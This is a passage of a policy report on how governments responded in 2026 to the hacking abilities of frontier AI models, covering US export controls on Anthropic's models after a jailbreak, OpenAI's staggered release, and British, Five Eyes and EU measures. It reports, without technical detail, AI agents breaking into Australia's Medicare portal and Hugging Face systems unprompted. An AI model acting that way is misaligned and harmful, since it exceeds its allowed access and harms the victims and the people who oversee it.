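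No court has decided the question. Legion, a legal technology start-up that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, its law firm, Spencer Fane, reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore still threaten to use the power against other developers, though a court might reject it.

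### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, perhaps because officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted Fable's filters.

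The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passed the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users then complained of restricted coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak allowed only routine defensive work, customers got a less useful model and little extra protection.

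Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

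On such a scale, Amazon's discovery would score very low for added ability, since Haiku could do the same. Officials could then ask for a fix within days instead of choosing between a shutdown and no action. But they would have to trust ratings from companies that lose money when the score is high.

### The request to OpenAI

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because they considered its abilities "Mythos-like", according to a source in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios said this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

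The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Quartz (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI gave a milder account to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) for *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

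CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general launch. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide on timing and scope.

The official was right about the law, since the executive order did not require OpenAI to wait. But the denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had received a green light. If Altman described the process accurately, the government was giving permission in practice, though it had no formal power to do so.

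OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. It had objected from the start to making such a process permanent, but after the launch Altman spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" and "many changes". He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
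| Instrument | Export licence requirement | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None |
| Users during the restriction | None at first; approved organisations for Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 partners at first |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Public explanation from the government | None in the directive | None published with the request |

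The request to OpenAI did much less damage than the directive to Anthropic. OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-5.5 until the new model was ready, while Anthropic's customers lost a product they had already started to build on. Officials also had time to talk to OpenAI before anyone depended on the new model.

### What the delays could achieve

If Amazon's jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, attackers could have used them through a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Officials who didn't yet know how far the jailbreak went could reasonably have wanted to stop access first and investigate afterwards.

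That argument supports a short pause better than an 18-day one. Anthropic could have helped establish how serious the jailbreak was if officials had given it the details along with the 90-minute deadline. The government could have restored access as soon as tests showed ordinary models produced the same results.

OpenAI used its preview to continue testing the safeguards with outside experts, and two weeks was long enough for that. Most organisations need more time to patch their systems, so the delay did little to prepare defenders who weren't among the partners. How much the delay protected the public depends mainly on whether Altman's "many changes" fixed anything serious.

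### Defenders and allies lose access too

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, almost immediately led an open letter from security specialists asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the directive. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, and Sandra McLeod, Zoom's security chief, both signed.

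The signatories wrote that "this action has taken the best models away from defenders," according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that the ability Amazon had found was useful for checking code and that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 also had it. Stamos told Axios that Fable could show how a flaw might be exploited, but only the Mythos models could turn this into a fully autonomous attack.

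Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, thought the letter contradicted itself, because if other models do the same work, defenders can switch to those and lose little. He also pointed out that most defenders could never use Mythos. This weakens the claim about Fable, whose filters already blocked much security work.

The argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which approved defenders were using to find flaws that weaker models missed. But the directive named only the two new models, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so partners presumably still had Mythos Preview. The directive probably slowed defensive work for two or three weeks without stopping it.

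Foreign defenders had more reason to worry. Project Glasswing also had foreign partners, but only American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. Anthropic was still negotiating access for others when the controls ended. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using the best American models (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). An ally that can lose a defensive tool overnight has good reason to build its own or buy one elsewhere, even if the Americans restore access quickly.

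### Unwritten rules

An administration official told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. That rule would explain why officials restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 but not GPT-5.5. It also weakens the suspicion that they were simply punishing Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. But the government never published a definition of Mythos's level, and there is no obvious way to derive one from test results, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on some tests and fell far behind it on others.

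In a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what the criteria were, whether the department had tested every developer's models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for new controls on emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required for the kind of letter the department had sent.

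Kessler's testimony at the same hearing is the clearest evidence that the government can enforce the voluntary system. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's procedure.

Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear doesn't fully explain the company's cooperation. OpenAI may have expected to benefit from a good relationship with officials whatever happened to Anthropic.

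### Whether developers will keep warning

Anthropic had warned about its models' hacking abilities more loudly than any other developer, and it received the harshest treatment. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought it had brought this on itself, writing that when a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Other developers could conclude that they should describe their models less vividly, or run fewer tests that might produce alarming results.

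Officials gave a different reason for the directive, saying they were angry that Anthropic had dismissed a warning from someone else. By that account, a developer protects itself by taking warnings seriously and talking to the government early, as OpenAI did. But early notice doesn't guarantee protection, since Anthropic told officials about Fable before its launch and still lost the model three days after it.

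The two cases therefore give developers more reason to warn officials in private than to warn the public, because a private briefing can give a company time to negotiate, while its opponents can quote a frightening press release. If developers act on this, everyone outside the briefings would be worse off, including staff at the town hall, who learn about new dangers from public statements.

So far, developers have kept issuing warnings, though nobody can count the ones they decided not to give. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and published the open letter on cyber defence. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, including Mythos 5. OpenAI's announcement is the best evidence that developers are still willing to warn, because it drew attention to one unreleased model only a month after the government had held back its predecessor.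 The open letter is weaker evidence, since no signatory risked a restriction by warning about models in general.

The directive may have more effect on outsiders who find jailbreaks. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. Researchers may hesitate to report a flaw if doing so could take a product away from millions of users, and competitors may be tempted to exaggerate one. Anthropic now invites researchers to submit jailbreaks directly through a reporting programme, so they can seek a fix without first involving the White House.

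## Britain, its allies and international responses

The companies behind the leading AI models are mostly American or Chinese. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The British government therefore has little direct control over what developers release, and has concentrated on finding out what the models can do and telling organisations how to prepare.

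### From test results to advice

AISI tests models with their developers' agreement. It tested Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic's announcement, and finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI released it. To help governments prepare, AISI tracks how fast models' hacking ability is growing. It also works with organisations such as the NCSC, which publish advice for businesses. Ministers can use AISI's results to decide what to spend and which laws to change, and financial regulators to decide what to expect of banks.

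AISI and the NCSC published quickly after the Zero Energy tests. Both did so on 1 December, 18 days after AISI finished testing the newer model.

Britain also keeps testing further from its intelligence agencies than the United States does. AISI runs the tests, rather than the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. Because GCHQ gathers foreign intelligence, the NCSC may have the same mixed motives about unknown flaws as the NSA. AISI also publishes enough detail for outsiders to find weaknesses in the tests, such as the set-up error in Zero Energy.

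The weakest point is the last step, because most organisations are free to ignore the NCSC's advice.

### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

British intelligence analysts share the PHIA probability yardstick, a scale on which each term stands for a range of probabilities. The NCSC uses it in every formal assessment. The table applies the scale to forecasts from the NCSC's annual review of 3 November, as reported in Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026); the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026); and a June judgement reported by RUSI.

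| Forecast | NCSC's term | Probability on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI will act as a "force multiplier" | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| By 2028, attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| By 2028, China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI hacking for geopolitical goals | Highly likely | 80–90% |
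| By 2028, attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals | Unlikely | 25–35% |

The 80–90% in the ransomware forecast is the chance of at least one attack anywhere in the country's critical infrastructure, not the chance that a particular hospital will be attacked. The attack wouldn't necessarily have to cut off a service to count. Ransomware had already disrupted London hospitals in 2024, so the new element is the use of AI. By the summer of 2025, criminals were using AI agents to extort healthcare providers and emergency services, which makes the forecast look cautious.

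The NCSC thinks China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and highly likely intends to do so. States already try to attack such infrastructure. Constantin reports that Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, for a failed attack in December 2025 that could have cut off electricity to half a million people in Poland.

The NCSC's figures don't yet show a surge in attacks. In the year to 31 August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 and rated 80 as nationally significant. It counted 204 nationally significant incidents in its previous review, although a change in how it classifies incidents could explain some of the fall. The period ended on the day the PaperCut attacker broke into the first victim, so the figures exclude the large campaigns of the autumn.

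Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. This fits how Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, explained the rise in incidents he expects. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Horne said AI had not invented new ways to attack, but that it was now possible to discover weaknesses "tolerated for far too long".

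Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said that defenders have a structural advantage because they control their own networks. But Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

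A bank has an advantage over an attacker because it can monitor every machine it owns, but it can't let an AI agent change its payment system without worrying about what might break. An attacker doesn't care if an agent crashes the victim's server. Defenders will benefit from their advantage only if they find safe ways to let AI act on what they see.

### The measures of 12 October

In October, the British government announced several measures against AI risks. The most immediate was to extend two pilots in which officials used frontier models to look for weaknesses in government systems. The pilots had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

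The UK government has described how some of the teams worked. One team ran ordinary scanning tools and gave the results to AI models, which first checked each lead against the source code, then looked for ways to combine separate flaws into an attack, and finally confirmed which findings were real. In another team, a person checked every line of the output and dealt with the false alarms. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the programme can't grow without more people who can do the checking.

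The government also said it would look at ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It planned to consider this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. As introduced in November 2025, the bill requires operators of essential services and some of their suppliers to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and submit a full report within 72 hours. To cover break-ins by developers' own models, Parliament would probably also have to place duties on AI companies, most of which are based abroad.

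A rule requiring developers to report near misses could be valuable. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and reporting them then might have led someone to look into them more closely. But the rule would help only if it described such signs clearly enough for an engineer to recognise them.

The NCSC and AISI are also working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan called a major attack on Britain like Australia's Medicare breach "likely, if not inevitable". Nobody had told OpenAI's agent to attack Medicare, so Narayan was warning about accidents at developers as well as about criminals and spies.

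Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was an appeal, since the government announced no power to block a release. Following it wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved.

### Advice after Zero Energy

When AISI published the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh wrote for the NCSC that the progress of frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, so organisations may need to reconsider risks they had accepted.

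The NCSC gave technical staff three priorities:

1. **Reduce what the internet can reach.** Disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online and put many of the remaining systems behind a login or a private network. Patch those that stay exposed "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor them continuously.
2. **Take old systems offline.** If staff can't scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, they should plan to replace or remove it, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in.
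3. **Strengthen everything else.** Use passkeys, which are much harder to steal than passwords, or a second proof of identity. Keep tested backups, practise responding to an incident and remove unsupported software.

The NCSC wrote that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic government standards. It also thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. The estimate is hard to interpret because "possible – perhaps likely" is looser than the terms on the probability scale and the NCSC didn't say how large the proportion might be.

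It also expected open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. If they lag by four to six months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and March and GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-May. An organisation that plans for December could therefore be more than half a year late.

Few organisations are close to meeting the NCSC's target of patching within hours. Verizon reports a median of 43 days, although the target covers only systems exposed to the internet. A town hall with one technician couldn't meet it for long. Disconnecting an old server is more realistic there than promising to patch it the night a fix appears.

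Hurried patching can also cause failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in the G20, warned in August 2026 that more flaws and faster patching "could themselves create operational and resilience challenges". *CTO at NCSC Summary*, a newsletter by the NCSC's chief technology officer, quotes the warning (Whitehouse, 2026).

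The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England, so British regulators are likely to take the warning seriously. They already require banks to show they can keep important services running through severe disruption. The NCSC wants patches installed sooner, while the board wants enough testing to install them safely. A bank can meet both aims only if it automates much of the testing or can quickly undo a bad update.

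### The five-country statement

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally transform both cyberattack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote.

They asked organisations to take five steps:

- limit unnecessary access and connections to the internet;
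- speed up patching;
- deal with systems that their makers no longer support;
- control who can log in to critical systems, and require strong proof of identity;
- prepare for break-ins by testing response plans and training staff.

They also urged defenders to use AI to find flaws, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster.

Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) pointed out that the statement gave little detail and mostly repeated standard advice. The agencies admitted that the steps were not new. They were writing mainly for boards and chief executives, who can approve a budget for replacing old equipment but don't need instructions for doing it. Standard precautions are also a reasonable place to start, since most incidents at large British organisations begin in familiar ways.

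A bigger weakness of the prediction is that the agencies didn't say what a "fundamental" transformation would look like or how many months they meant. Models' abilities advanced quickly, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's hardened network by December. There is less evidence that attacks increased. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the statement, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

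Officials told Axios that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models partly explained the urgency. These models were much cheaper than the leading American ones and had come closer to matching them sooner than intelligence agencies expected. If so, the agencies were partly warning that American companies' restrictions would not stay effective for long.

The statement came ten days after the US government had barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cybersecurity Dive treated both as signs of the same alarm. The ban also applied to citizens of the other four countries, so the United States was urging its closest allies to defend themselves with AI while denying them two of the best models.

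Three days after an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia's cyber agency signed the statement, a shared warning about what AI might do. The agencies that issued it had no way of learning about the break-in, because OpenAI itself hadn't noticed it.

### Reporting duties in Australia and the European Union

Australian law already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them. This rule doesn't help when the victim hasn't noticed the break-in, as in the Medicare case. Requiring developers to report incidents would fill part of this gap, since OpenAI had recorded the incident internally 29 days before it told the government.

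The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, power to enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

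A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the law. Companies that don't sign it must show that they comply in some other way. The code lists "cyber offence" among four risks that every signatory must assess. This covers models that make attacks easier for unskilled people or increase the damage attackers can do, for example by finding flaws automatically. Loss of control is listed separately, so the code covers both misuse and unauthorised action by a model.

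Signatories report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They have two days to make a first report after learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

If the Medicare portal had been in Europe and the break-in had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, about three and a half weeks before it told Australia on 10 September. The rule would not have shortened the time before OpenAI found the break-in, and the code doesn't guarantee that the AI Office would tell the victim.

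The Act is harder to apply to a model that a company never releases, because its duties mainly concern models on the European market. OpenAI's research model at Hugging Face was not for sale anywhere. Governments that want to hear about dangerous internal models would need rules that apply before a product exists.

European officials also have no general right to test a model before its release. Under the code, a developer must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of launch, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The Commission can then demand access to run its own tests, but this does not replace early access to a restricted model. During the American ban, no European agency could have used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence from the US government.

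### How the approaches compare

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees a model before release | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | AISI, if the developer agrees | No body has a general right to test it; the AI Office receives a risk report around launch |
| Whether officials publish findings | Rarely; the testing framework is secret | Often, with methods and limitations | Developers' full reports are confidential, though the code can require a public summary |
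| Whether anyone can stop a release | Not under the executive order, but the government has used export controls | No law specifically for this purpose | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing |

The United States has the most practical power because the companies are on its territory, but it has explained its decisions least. Britain has little such power, but its published tests let a Canadian hospital or an Indian bank learn what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. AISI relies on the goodwill of developers, who could stop cooperating if they disliked the results. It may also depend on the US government, since the Cabinet Office said that AISI's tests of the latest models in October followed work with developers and the US government.

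The EU has the clearest legal power to withdraw a model, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The power to withdraw is mainly a remedy after launch, and it would do little about an open-weight model because the Commission can't recall copies people have already downloaded. None of the three approaches gives officials a reliable way to keep such a model from attackers.

### What countries without access can do

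Countries without a frontier model can still follow most of the advice. New Zealand's NCSC tells organisations to assume that someone will break in, because AI leaves less time to install patches and some zero-days are difficult to prevent or detect. It recommends several layers of defence, monitoring for suspicious behaviour and a good response plan. It also says that exposing fewer systems to the internet is one of the most effective ways to limit attacks. A small country can pay for much of this with its existing budget and give priority to hospitals and water companies.

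Other countries also benefit when Project Glasswing's partners fix flaws, as long as their organisations install the updates. These fixes do not cover software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system. That country's own specialists can search it for flaws with an open-weight model, as attackers probably will.

Running a model domestically also avoids a problem raised by RUSI, a British defence think tank. An AI tool that protects defence or critical infrastructure may have to process secret source code and system designs. If a foreign company runs the tool, its security, staff and future owners become matters of national security. RUSI's commentary warns against unnecessary dependence but accepts that Britain can't realistically build everything itself. Most countries have far less money and computing power than Britain, so they will have to choose which few systems are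 too sensitive for a foreign provider.

These countries have much less influence over whether they get advance warning. Unless a developer or an ally chooses to tell them, they will usually learn about a dangerous new model when the public does. They could ask for advance notice and the right to test models in return for government contracts, or negotiate as a group, since a developer can more easily ignore one small market than twenty.
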